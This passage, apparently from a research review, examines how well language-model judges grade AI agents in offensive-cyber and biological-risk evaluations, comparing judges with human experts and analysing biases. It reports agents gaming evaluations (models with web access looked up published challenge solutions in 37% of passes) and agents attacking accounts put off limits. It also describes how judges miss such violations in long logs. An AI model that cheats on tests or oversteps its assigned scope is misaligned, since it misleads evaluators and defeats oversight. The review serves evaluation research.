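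A kappa of −0.33 means that the judge's marks tended to be the opposite of the raters'. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that weak summaries can erase or distort technical evidence. Distortion fits the negative values better, because if Grok's summaries had only left out the evidence, the judges would have had to guess and kappa would have been near zero. A fault in the pipeline would also fit. In either case, an evaluator who hadn't compared the judges' marks with human ones would have had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

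The 0.72 is probably a little too high, because it is the best of twelve results and the researchers used the same 60 logs both to pick the best and to measure it. It's also unclear how expert the raters were, because the paper doesn't give their qualifications, although it describes the work as beyond lay annotators. The raters often needed several hours per log at first, and later needed less than an hour.

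### Three judges and one security expert

*SecRespond*, a defensive benchmark, reports the highest agreement in this field, with a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted kappa of 0.94 between its judges and a human expert. An agent receives a copy of a hacked computer's disk and the alerts from the computer's security software, then must work out what happened and write a cleanup plan. The benchmark includes ten such computers and 280 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, a grader gives up to three points for finding and explaining the problem and up to two for the proposed repair.

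The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, and the final score was the average of their scores. A security expert, who couldn't see the judges' scores, graded ten trajectories on each of 60 randomly chosen checkpoints. The expert and the judges were within one point of each other on 98% of the checkpoints.

This is strong evidence, but the correlation of 0.96 is surprisingly high given how the judges compare with one another. Any two of them gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.87. The expert therefore seems to have agreed with the judges more than they agreed among themselves. Averaging three judges explains some of this, because their errors partly cancel out. The method of comparison might explain more, but it is unclear from the published description whether the team compared 600 separate scores or first averaged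 the ten trajectories for each checkpoint. If the team averaged the trajectories first, much of the disagreement about single reports would have disappeared, as it did in the *LabCompiler* audit of laboratory protocols.

The judges also had a great deal of help from the benchmark's builders, who had carried out each attack themselves and knew what was on the disk. For each checkpoint, the builders could write down what counted as a pass and where the evidence was. A judge with that information mostly has to decide whether a report mentions a known fact. Evaluators can rarely provide the same help when they grade an attack, because an agent may find a route that nobody wrote down. Each DeepRed challenge has a single solution path, which avoids this problem but makes the challenges less like a real network.

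### A tree of yes-or-no questions

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) used full penetration tests to find out whether judges can assess both what an agent achieved and how it worked. An agent running on GPT-4.1 had to gain administrator control over part of a practice network of five machines. The researchers, who work at the security company dreadnode, graded three of its trajectories, which averaged 138 tool calls (commands and other requests the agent sent to software).

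Their rubric is a tree. The top level is the overall quality of the test, and each branch divides into narrower requirements until it reaches questions with a yes-or-no answer. For a loaf of bread, "bake the loaf well" might divide into "produce a sound loaf" and "look after the kitchen", and the second of these might end in the question "did the baker turn off the oven?" The judge answers one question at a time, and a program combines the answers into a weighted average at each level. The questions fall into three categories:

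- *Objectives* are results, such as gaining control of a machine.
- *Operational security* covers how quietly and carefully the agent worked.
- *Tradecraft* covers thoroughness, including whether the agent tried another method after a setback.

Experienced penetration testers answered the same questions, and the researchers treated their answers as correct. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the judge's positive answers that are right, and *recall* ($R$) is the share of the true positives that the judge finds:

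$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose 10 of a baker's 100 actions break a hygiene rule, and a judge flags 12 actions, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80, so F1 is 0.73. The 86 actions that the judge correctly left unflagged don't count toward F1, so, as with kappa, a judge can't score well by passing everything when violations are rare.

The researchers tried thirteen judges. Random marking scored 0.49, and the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.83. These are some of the results:

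| Judge | Overall F1 | Objectives | Operational security | Tradecraft | Cost per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | $8.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | $5.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | $1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 | $0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 | $14.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.16 | $0.16 |
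| o3-mini | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.34 | $0.13 |

The researchers' figures imply that a human tester cost about $94 per trajectory, for roughly 45 minutes of work at $120 an hour.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came much closer to the testers on objectives (0.86) than on operational security (0.50). Ten of the thirteen judges showed this pattern, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and Kimi K2 scored about the same on both. GPT-4.1 was the best judge of operational security, at 0.88. The agent it graded also ran on GPT-4.1, which may have raised or lowered its scores, but the study can't isolate that effect.

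An evaluator who chose a judge by its overall score would therefore have picked the wrong one for assessing stealth. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using different models for different categories, which is sensible in principle, but three trajectories are too few to base the choice on.

The researchers probably calculated the overall and category scores in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.72 overall but no more than 0.56 in any category, and three other judges, including Kimi K2, also scored higher overall than in any category. That can't happen if all the scores are ordinary F1 scores for the same answers, because the overall score would have to lie between the lowest and highest category scores. GPT-4.1's overall F1 of 0.79 is also below both its precision (0.88) and its recall (0.80), so it must be an average of several F1 scores.

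If the testers gave few positive answers in a category, a judge could miss those few, get nearly everything else right, and still have an F1 near zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score of 0.07 therefore doesn't mean that it answered 93% of the questions wrongly. Objectives make up most of the rubric, so the figures for operational security depend on fewer questions. The gap between 0.86 and 0.50 is a reason to suspect that judges are worse at assessing stealth, but we can't tell from it how much worse.

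### Three ways the judges went wrong

Some judges didn't read enough of the log. The full log was too long for some models' input, so the judges used search tools to look through it. One requirement put a particular account off limits, but in some runs the agent attacked it anyway. Several open-weight judges read a handful of the agent's commands, found no mention of the account and marked the requirement as met, with more than a hundred commands still unread. The frontier models searched for the account's name and found the breach.

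This failure matters most when the judge has to decide that something didn't happen, because that requires checking the whole record, whereas a single line can prove that something did. A judge that skims will tend to pass the agent on every such question, which would make the agent look more disciplined in a safety evaluation than it was.

Other judges misunderstood the vocabulary. Penetration testers distinguish between repeatedly guessing passwords at a login prompt and recovering them from scrambled copies already obtained. One rule in the rubric covered only guessing at a login prompt, but some frontier models also applied it to recovering passwords from copies and failed the agent.

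Judges also invented requirements. On a question about whether the agent had avoided repeating work, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the agent for exploring the network too little. A separate question already covered exploration, so the agent was marked down twice for the same supposed fault.

Caldwell and colleagues report that more explicit wording fixed the examples in which judges misunderstood terms or invented requirements. They also report that it improved the F1 scores, but don't say by how much. A judge will naturally do better on the same trajectory after an evaluator rewrites the question it got wrong, so a real test would use new trajectories from a different agent.

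The testers who supplied the reference answers had also helped write the rubric, so they knew what each question meant even where its wording was incomplete. The judge had only the wording. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect gaps in the rubric rather than in the judge's knowledge of security, and an outside tester might have had trouble with the same questions. The researchers say that similarly skilled people didn't disagree when grading the same trajectory, but this is less reassuring if those people shared an understanding of the rubric.

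Repeating the grading would not have removed these errors. The researchers ran every judge five times on each trajectory, and classification performance varied by at most about ±0.065. They conclude that taking a majority vote over several runs of the same judge would not be worth the extra runs. The low variation also means that a narrow interval around a judge's score mostly reflects the judge's consistency, and is weak evidence of how the judge would do on another network or with an agent that makes different mistakes.

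### Why checkpoints are easier to judge than craft

Evidence that an agent reached a checkpoint is usually in one place, such as a machine's response when the agent gains access. The supplier's responses provided similar evidence in RAND's DNA-ordering test. A judge that finds the response can tell whether the agent reached the checkpoint without knowing much about the methods it used.

Evidence about craft is often spread over the whole log or missing from it. A log contains what the agent typed and what came back, but generally not what the defenders' monitoring software recorded. To judge whether the agent was stealthy, a grader therefore has to know what traces a given command leaves on a given system. A penetration tester knows this from experience. Caldwell and colleagues make the same point about operational security, and suggest training judges on this knowledge or letting them look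 it up.

Craft also involves standards that experts can reasonably apply differently. Two experts may agree that an operation succeeded but disagree about whether it was carried out efficiently. A judge can then be marked wrong because its grade matches one expert's view but is compared with the other's.

GPT-4.1's score of 0.88 on operational security suggests that methods are not always harder to grade than results. A precise question about craft, such as whether the agent used a particular tool, can be as easy to grade as any checkpoint. The difficulty depends on whether the answer is visible in the log, which is more often true of results than of methods.

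Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that capture-the-flag challenges leave out stealth and interaction with defenders, which matter a great deal in an attack on a real company. Counting captured flags therefore doesn't measure an agent's ability in these areas. The best public evidence that a language-model judge can assess it comes from three trajectories on one practice network.

### Five testers and 4,897 actions

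There is much more data on the narrower question of whether an agent stayed within the limits of its assignment. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 trajectories from the ScopeBench tasks. Five professional penetration testers labelled each of the 4,897 tool calls as acceptable or a violation. Under the majority label, which was the reference, 7.7% of the calls were violations.

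The team scored each tester against the majority of the other four to find out what F1 score a good human would get. The scores averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. The team then tested eight judges in June 2026, including much more recent models than those in the PentestJudge study. The best judge was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with an F1 of 0.66. The best proprietary judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.60.

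These scores are lower than PentestJudge's 0.83, but the score expected by chance is also much lower on this task. Because violations are so rare, a judge that flagged calls by tossing a coin would have an F1 of only about 0.13. GLM-5.2 scored far above that and slightly above the lowest-scoring tester, but clearly below the average tester.

Most of GLM-5.2's errors were false alarms. The published rates imply that it caught about 325 of the 377 violations, missed about 52, and flagged about 290 calls that most of the testers had accepted. An evaluator who only counted its flags would therefore conclude that agents break the rules about 60% more often than the testers thought.

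Calculating kappa from the same figures gives about 0.62 for the judge, close to the testers' average of 0.64 with one another. These kappas make the judge look closer to a tester than it is, because the judge's measures agreement with a majority vote, which is steadier than any one person's labels, while the testers' measures agreement between individuals. The F1 scores compare both the judge and the testers with a majority, and the judge's is lower by 0.12 or 0.13.

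When given only a general policy and the proposed action, seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations, because the specific limits were in the user's request. Adding the request raised recall to between 0.60 and 0.94, depending on the judge.

Giving a judge more context doesn't reliably bring it closer to the experts. When the log of earlier actions was added, GLM-5.2's recall rose from 0.79 to 0.87, but Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.91 to 0.59 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.81 to 0.43, although Sonnet's flags became more accurate. The agent's explanations can't have caused these falls, because this version of the log left them out. Perhaps a long run of ordinary steps makes the next one look ordinary too, or perhaps the limits in the request get less attention when there is more to read.

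Each judge ran only once in each condition, and Caldwell and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals. The 4,897 calls come from only 100 trajectories and 30 tasks, so they contain less information than 4,897 independent calls would. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, had also generated some of the trajectories. Still, having five experts on every item is unusually good, and these results are the clearest evidence that a mid-2026 judge can fall short of professionals on a question about how an agent behaved.

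### Scores for craft without an expert check

Some systems score skill much more broadly. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) presents CTFJudge, which was built for a set of 50 capture-the-flag challenges. CTFJudge compares a summary of the agent's trajectory with a summary of an expert's written solution. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores six qualities, including technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability, and their average is the agent's "competency index".

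An expert wrote each solution, but the paper's main text reports no comparison between the judge's scores and scores from human graders. It does report that successful runs scored higher than failed ones. This is weak support for the judge's scores, because the judge could usually tell from the trajectory whether the agent had succeeded, and knowing that a run had failed may well have led it to score the agent's technique lower.

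The judge's scores for reconnaissance and for understanding the vulnerability hardly changed between successful and failed runs, while those for exploitation, efficiency and adaptability dropped sharply. So the judge wasn't simply marking down everything in a failed run, but it might have inferred low scores from the failure for the three qualities that seem most closely connected with it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, yet Pro had the higher index. Shao and colleagues attribute this to Flash's less systematic approach. They may be right, but the same result could occur if the judge marked agents down for departing from the expert's route, since the index measures how closely a trajectory matches a single written solution. A few penetration testers could tell the two explanations apart by grading the same trajectories without seeing that solution.

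### Did the agent really break in?

Even a captured flag doesn't show that an agent solved the challenge if it could have found the answer another way. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models with web access on 23 challenges from Cybench, a public collection. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 times but cheated in 78 of those passes (37%), mostly by searching for published solutions. GPT-5.4 cheated on eight of the ten challenges it passed.

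These figures depend on how well the team can tell honest solutions from dishonest ones, which is sometimes hard. For example, running a command that reads a file containing the flag is cheating if the agent does it on the test's own machinery, but it is the goal of the challenge if the agent does it on a machine it has just broken into. Each model attempted every challenge under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

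Kouremetis and colleagues didn't test the judge independently beforehand. They relied on results from ScopeJudge, where the model did not do well. Its best F1 was 0.55, and it caught only 44% of the violations when it could read the complete log up to each action. These results do little to validate the judge for checking finished transcripts for cheating, a different task at which it may do better or worse.

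The researchers read several hundred transcripts by hand to see where the judge failed. The judge worked well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, sometimes because the evidence was about 200 steps in. The average transcript in the study was about 111 messages long, so the problem affected ordinary cases. The judge was a newer model than those in PentestJudge a year earlier and was told to read everything, but it failed in much the same way as that study's weaker judges.

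The team responded by adding three more stages. A program searched every transcript for suspicious patterns, such as the name of the competition in a web search. The judge then rechecked any transcript it had passed but the program had flagged. Finally, a person resolved the remaining disagreements and checked the verdicts in which the judge had only medium confidence.

This is a sensible design, because the program is as thorough on long transcripts as on short ones and the judge can recognise an innocent explanation. But the system accepted a transcript as clean if neither the judge nor the program found anything, so an unusual form of cheating could pass both. The judge could also dismiss the program's alarm on the second look without a person necessarily seeing it. The researchers don't report how often the judge agreed with the human reviewer, so it is unknown how much cheating was missed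 in either way.

If the judge misses cheating, a model gets credit for break-ins it can't perform, and the evaluator overestimates the danger. If the judge mistakes a real break-in for cheating, the evaluator discards evidence of capability. The human reviewer paid particular attention to this second error, in which a legitimate attack contains a command that looks like cheating.

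## How far do experts agree with one another?

Two experts who grade the same plan often give it different scores, and a language-model judge can't match both. If the experts differ a lot, even an excellent judge will seem to make many errors. Knowing how well the experts agree with one another therefore helps in deciding whether a judge agrees with them well enough.

### Matching the panel but none of its members

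Suppose three bakers score a bread recipe out of 100 and give it 40, 50 and 75, for an average of 55. A judge that also gives it 55 matches the panel's average exactly, but its score is 5 points from the nearest baker's and 20 from the furthest. The judge differs from the bakers by an average of about 13 points, while the bakers differ from one another by an average of about 23.

This happens because averaging cancels out part of each person's error. Suppose each baker's score is the recipe's true score plus a random error of typical size $\sigma$. Two bakers' scores typically differ by about $1.4\sigma$. A judge that always gave the true score would typically differ from each baker by $\sigma$, but from the average of three bakers by only about $0.6\sigma$.

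So a judge can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with one another, simply by being more consistent. It may still be wrong, because the "true score" in this calculation is only the average that a very large panel of similar experts would give, and that average can be wrong.

### How well could a perfect judge do on FUSE?

The judge's rank correlation with the average of three experts was 0.63 on FUSE's harm answers. We can estimate the correlation a perfect judge would have reached to see how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the experts' inconsistency.

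Jin and colleagues report an ICC of 0.853 for a single expert on these answers (95% interval 0.76 to 0.90). The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one grader, $r$, into the reliability of the average of $k$ graders:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r} \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.853}{1 + 2 \times 0.853} \approx 0.95$$

About 95% of the variance in the experts' average reflects real differences between answers, and the rest is noise. A perfect judge would reproduce the real differences but couldn't predict the noise, so its correlation with the average would be about $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97$.

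Correcting for noise in the experts' grades raises the judge's correlation only from 0.63 to about 0.65 (0.63 divided by 0.97). That noise therefore explains very little of the gap between 0.63 and a perfect 1.

The calculation is approximate because it applies a formula for ordinary correlations to a rank correlation and uses the absolute-agreement ICC, which counts consistent differences in strictness between experts as error. But the conclusion still holds. Even at the bottom of the ICC's interval, the ceiling would be about 0.95, well above 0.79, the top of the interval for the judge's correlation.

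Jin and colleagues describe the experts' agreement with one another as the limit on how closely a judge can follow their consensus. By the reasoning above, the limit is somewhat higher. A more practical benchmark is how well a human substitute would do. By the same formulas, one expert's scores should correlate at about 0.89 with the average of the other two, so on harm GPT-4o-mini was a much worse substitute than another expert would have been.

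### Fields where experts agree less

Judges can look much better in fields where experts agree less. Neither of the following examples involves hazardous material.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, collected 1,100 questions in law and finance from 182 professionals, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. To choose a judge, they compared three models with two experts on 101 of the questions. Each grader marked which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Agreement with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

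The two best judges scored slightly higher than a human expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1 (0.80 against 0.81), which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. These differences are too small to show that either is better, and Akyürek and colleagues sensibly chose o4-mini because it was cheap.

In *PRBench*, "as good as an expert" means that o4-mini could replace one of the two experts and the two sets of marks would agree about as well as before. This doesn't show that o4-mini knows as much law as a lawyer, because the rubric writers were told to include in every criterion all the information needed to grade it, so the rubric already contained much of the expertise. It also doesn't show that o4-mini's marks were nearly perfect. If the experts made independent errors at similar rates, a judge that was always right would have agreed with each of them at a kappa of about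 0.77.

Experts agreed even less in *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). An automated system wrote reports on AI research, and 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI each compared one pair of reports, with five people assigned to each of the ten pairs. Two people who saw the same pair preferred the same report only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

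Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does. That may well be true, although the 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58% agreement with one another. More importantly, the experts' consensus was weak. If a share $p$ of experts prefers the more popular report in each pair, two experts agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.58 when $p$ is 0.7. So a judge that always chose the more popular report would agree with individual experts only about 70% of the time.

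| | Expert with expert | Judge with experts | Perfect judge (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE, harm answers (correlation or ICC) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| *PRBench*, law and finance (kappa) | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.77 |
| AI research reports (percentage agreement) | 58% | 68% | 70% |

The rows use different measures, so only the numbers within a row are comparable. GPT-5.5 came closest to its ceiling on the reports, where the ceiling meant least because the experts agreed so poorly. On that task, being "as good as an expert" means being good at guessing which report a divided group will slightly prefer. If biologists agreed this poorly about which plans would work, neither their grades nor those of a judge that matched them would be of much use to an evaluator.

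### How panels have scored attack plans

Experts can also discuss their disagreements before they settle on a score, as they did in an early RAND test of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams played attackers and wrote plans, some with a mid-2023 language model and some with only the internet. Four biologists scored each plan's biological feasibility and four security specialists scored its operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a plan with a 1 and a 9 would get 3 rather than the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

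The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts score alone, hear one another's reasons and then score again. At a two-day meeting, the expert who had given a plan its lowest score spoke first, followed by the one who had given the highest. The others then added any new points, and everyone submitted a final score.

The meeting lowered scores by more than half a point on average. Plans from teams with a language model averaged 0.22 points below those from teams without one, a difference that was less than half as large and wasn't statistically significant. However, a fall that affected all the plans equally wouldn't change the comparison between the groups.

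The scores likely fell in part because each expert had noticed different flaws and the meeting made all of them known to everyone. If so, experts who work alone tend to overrate plans. FUSE's experts worked independently, so their harm scores may also be a little high, and the judge's offset would then be even larger than it looks. But the scores may also have fallen because the harshest critic always spoke first.

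Only four specialists scored one plan, whose team had started late, and they did so without the formal discussion. That plan received the highest score, 5.24, just ahead of another at 5.11. If the discussion had lowered its score by the average amount, it would have come second. Which plan ranked as most dangerous may therefore have depended on the scoring procedure.

The final scores also can't show how reliable the experts were, because the experts had heard one another's arguments by then. Measuring their reliability would require the scores from before the meeting.

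In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each completed five written tasks. Half of the participants had access to GPT-4. An outside specialist with a doctorate in virology graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second specialist confirmed the scores, and a language-model judge provided a third check. The human graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

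A reviewer who has seen a reasonable score will usually accept it, so confirming a score is different from grading independently. OpenAI's description of the scoring also omits how often the second specialist or the judge objected. The results therefore rest largely on one person's standards. That matters little for comparing people with and without GPT-4, but it matters more for OpenAI's count of people who reached 8 out of 10 for accuracy, because a slightly stricter grader could have changed that count considerably.

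*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a cybersecurity study, provides better evidence of reliability. Forty people each spent eight hours attacking a practice network, half of them with help from a language model. The researchers checked the participants' reports against evidence of what they had done and compiled 128 distinct security findings. Two cybersecurity experts independently rated the severity of each finding on five levels, from informational to critical.

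The two experts agreed on 115 of the 128 findings (90%), with a kappa of 0.859. The weighted kappa was higher, at 0.912, which suggests that most disputes were between neighbouring levels. A third expert reviewed the 13 disputed findings, and the three settled them by discussion and majority vote.

Agreement was probably this high because the experts were rating things that had already happened. Someone had broken into the machine or read the file, and the level definitions covered how much access that represented. Yu and colleagues used the same procedure to classify 1,131 moments when a participant stepped in to direct the model. Kappa was lower, at 0.709, for whether the model then continued, widened or changed its line of attack. Grading a written biological plan is harder than either task because the plan has not been carried out.

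### Strict and lenient graders

Much of the disagreement among FUSE's experts came from how severely they marked. On harm, one expert's scores averaged 36 out of 100, while the other two averaged 44 and 46. The strict expert scored in steps of five and never gave full marks on any of the four harm criteria. If the threshold for a dangerous answer were 40, the average answer would be dangerous by two experts' scores and acceptable by the third's.

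When Jin and colleagues stretched the strict expert's harm scores to fill the whole scale, the experts' ICC rose from 0.853 to 0.907, and the judge's offset fell from 18.4 points to 15.4. So about a sixth of the judge's apparent overscoring came from how one expert marked. Jin and colleagues kept the original scores as their main result, which seems right because the strict expert may have had the better standards.

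The experts differed most in their scores for innovation, meaning how far an answer goes beyond what is already public. Their averages were 4.1, 4.4 and 9.8 out of 25, although they ranked the answers similarly. The average of the three experts' scores had a reliability of 0.71, which implies only about 0.45 for a single expert. A judge that averaged 10 points for innovation would look almost perfectly calibrated against one expert, but its average would be more than double those of the other two.

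Experts who agree closely on scores can still disagree about categories. On FUSE's three verdicts, the experts' kappa with one another was 0.71 for defence and 0.68 for harm. The judge's kappa for defence was 0.52, which looks less poor compared with the experts' 0.71 than with a perfect 1.

### Mistakes that all the experts make

The ceiling calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose three bakers who have always worked at sea level grade a recipe for a bakery high in the mountains, where dough rises faster. All three approve the usual proving time, and the loaf collapses. Their measured reliability is high because they agree perfectly, and a judge trained on the same cookbooks would score higher than one that disagreed with them because it had identified the problem.

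The lack of disagreement in the PentestJudge study doesn't prove that its experts were right. Discussion doesn't rule out shared mistakes either, because experts can only tell each other about flaws that at least one of them has noticed. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by checking each finding against a record of what had happened on the network, but evaluators of biological plans usually have no such record.

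There is little reason to think that mistakes shared by the three specialists explain the low correlation on FUSE's harm answers. They could in principle, if GPT-4o-mini had repeatedly detected something that all three missed, but it was a small model, and the judges from other families agreed with it even less than the experts did.

### Fifty answers and three experts

The *PRBench* comparison covered 101 tasks, or roughly 3,500 yes-or-no decisions if their rubrics were of average length. That is far more than FUSE's 50 items per test, but only two experts graded each task.

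The number of experts can matter more than the number of answers. Jin and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the 50 items, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of items but not on the choice of experts. Three experts are enough to compare the order of the answers. Using five equally reliable experts would raise the ceiling for harm only from about 0.97 to 0.98.

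Three experts are far too few to establish how strictly experts grade in general. Their average harm scores were 36, 44 and 46, which gives a rough 95% interval of 42 plus or minus about 13 points for the average of all similar experts. The judge's average of 60 is above that interval, so the judge was probably too generous by most experts' standards. But the true gap between the judge and the average expert could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 31 points, and having the same three experts grade another thousand answers would hardly narrow that range.

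## Do judges reward length, confidence and familiar style?

A judge's score can depend on a plan's style as well as its content. Two bread recipes with the same steps may get different scores because one is longer, is worded more confidently or resembles the judge's own writing. These effects can be more harmful than a constant offset in scores because they can change how models rank. For example, a judge that favors confident writing raises the rank of models that write confidently relative to those that write cautiously.

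Very little of this research used hazardous plans. Jin and colleagues checked whether FUSE's judge favoured its own model family on chemical and biological answers. Another study varied the style of harmful text, but the text covered subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. The evidence on hedging and assertiveness, and most of the evidence on length and cited authority, comes from ordinary questions, so applying it to attack plans is an inference.

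Most of the experiments also had judges choose between two answers, whereas evaluators usually score hazardous plans one at a time. When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference decides the choice, so a large effect in these experiments might amount to only a point or two on a 100-point scale.

### When a preference for length is a bias

A longer plan often deserves a higher score because it contains more correct steps, so a correlation between length and the judge's scores doesn't show bias. The judge is biased toward length if length raises its scores more than it raises the experts' scores on the same plans.

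Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give the full account of the statistical method that AISI introduced in *LLM judges on trial*. It is a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. For one judge, one group of experts and answers of different lengths, the scoring version looks like this:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 (G \times L)$$

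$G$ is +1 if the judge gave the score and −1 if an expert did. $L$ is the answer's length compared with the average. The result, $\phi$, is a position on a hidden continuous scale, which a set of cutpoints $c_j$ divides into the scores that graders can actually give:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score} \le j)}{P(\text{score} > j)} = c_j - \phi$$

A higher $\phi$ makes high scores more likely. The regression estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the step from 5 to 6 doesn't have to be as large as the step from 9 to 10.

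As an invented example, suppose bakers and a judge score the same short and long recipes out of 100, with $L$ equal to −1 for short recipes and +1 for long ones.

| | Short recipes | Long recipes | Gain from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers' average | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Judge's average | 50 | 78 | +28 |
| Judge minus bakers | +10 | +26 | +16 |

The four coefficients are then:

- $\beta_0 = 55$, the average of all the scores.
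- $\beta_1 = 9$, half the judge's overall offset of 18 points. It is half because $G$ runs from −1 to +1.
- $\beta_2 = 10$, half the average gain from length, which is 20 points.
- $\beta_3 = 4$, the interaction. The judge's scores rise by $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = 14$ for each unit of $L$ and the bakers' by $\beta_2 - \beta_3 = 6$.

The judge's score for a long recipe is $55 + 9 + 10 + 4 = 78$, as in the table. The judge gives long recipes 28 more points than short ones. The bakers also prefer long recipes, by 12 points, so 12 of the judge's 28 may be deserved. The other 16 are suspect, and only $\beta_3$ measures them. Subtracting just the 18-point offset from the judge's scores would leave short recipes 8 points too low and long ones 8 points too high.

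Even a clear interaction doesn't prove length bias. A judge that ignores length but spreads its scores more than twice as widely as the bakers do would produce the same table, because the long recipes really are better. To check, an evaluator could compare good and bad recipes of equal length. If the judge's scores differ more than the bakers' there too, it is probably spreading its scores more widely in general.

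Dubois and colleagues demonstrate length bias with pairwise choices, where the difference in length between the two answers replaces $L$ and each grader has a separate slope. Both the human's and the judge's choices depended on length, the judge's more strongly, and adding length to the regression improved its predictions. They interpret a positive slope as a preference for length regardless of quality. This seems hasty, because a grader who rightly prefers more complete answers would also have a positive slope. The difference between the judge's slope and the human's is better evidence of length bias.

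In another demonstration, two judges each appeared to favour the model from their own family, although the uncertainty intervals partly overlapped. In a third, the graders disagreed mostly about how generous to be. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was below zero but rose substantially once the regression removed each grader's average level.

All of these demonstrations use simulated data, so they show that the method can find such patterns but aren't evidence about any real judge. No one appears to have published this kind of analysis for hazardous plans, although FUSE's 100 expert-scored items would be enough for a first attempt.

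### The same content at greater length

Longer answers may be better, so experiments can test for length bias by padding an answer without adding anything to it. Soumik (2026) did this in a study also called *Judging the Judges*, which is unrelated to the comparison of search-result graders. Each of 50 pairs contained an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The padding added no content, so the right verdict was always a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

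Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version (−0.12), but with 50 pairs that could easily be chance. In another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer was cut off and missing content, each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So a judge can be good at noticing missing content and still reward padding.

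Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, got a much more reassuring result with 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and no judge's correlation exceeded 0.011. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test, had a correlation of only 0.001. The answers in Norman and colleagues' test differed in quality as well as length, so the test could have missed a preference for padding if the longer answers were often worse. Norman and colleagues limit the finding to a single pairwise rubric.

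The newest models may penalize padding instead of rewarding it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They measured how often changing one answer flipped the verdict, and subtracted how often it flipped when they sent the same prompt again. By this measure, padding the better answer flipped more than 5 verdicts in 100 for each of the five judges, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model in the same test, rewarded padding.

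Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so they could detect a judge that rewards padding but not one that punishes it. Padding the worse answer makes the right verdict easier for a judge that punishes padding, so that judge looks unbiased.

In three of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues padded an answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone. Averaged over these tests, the 2026 judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. But both answers in each pair were correct, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent. Padding and emotional language make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

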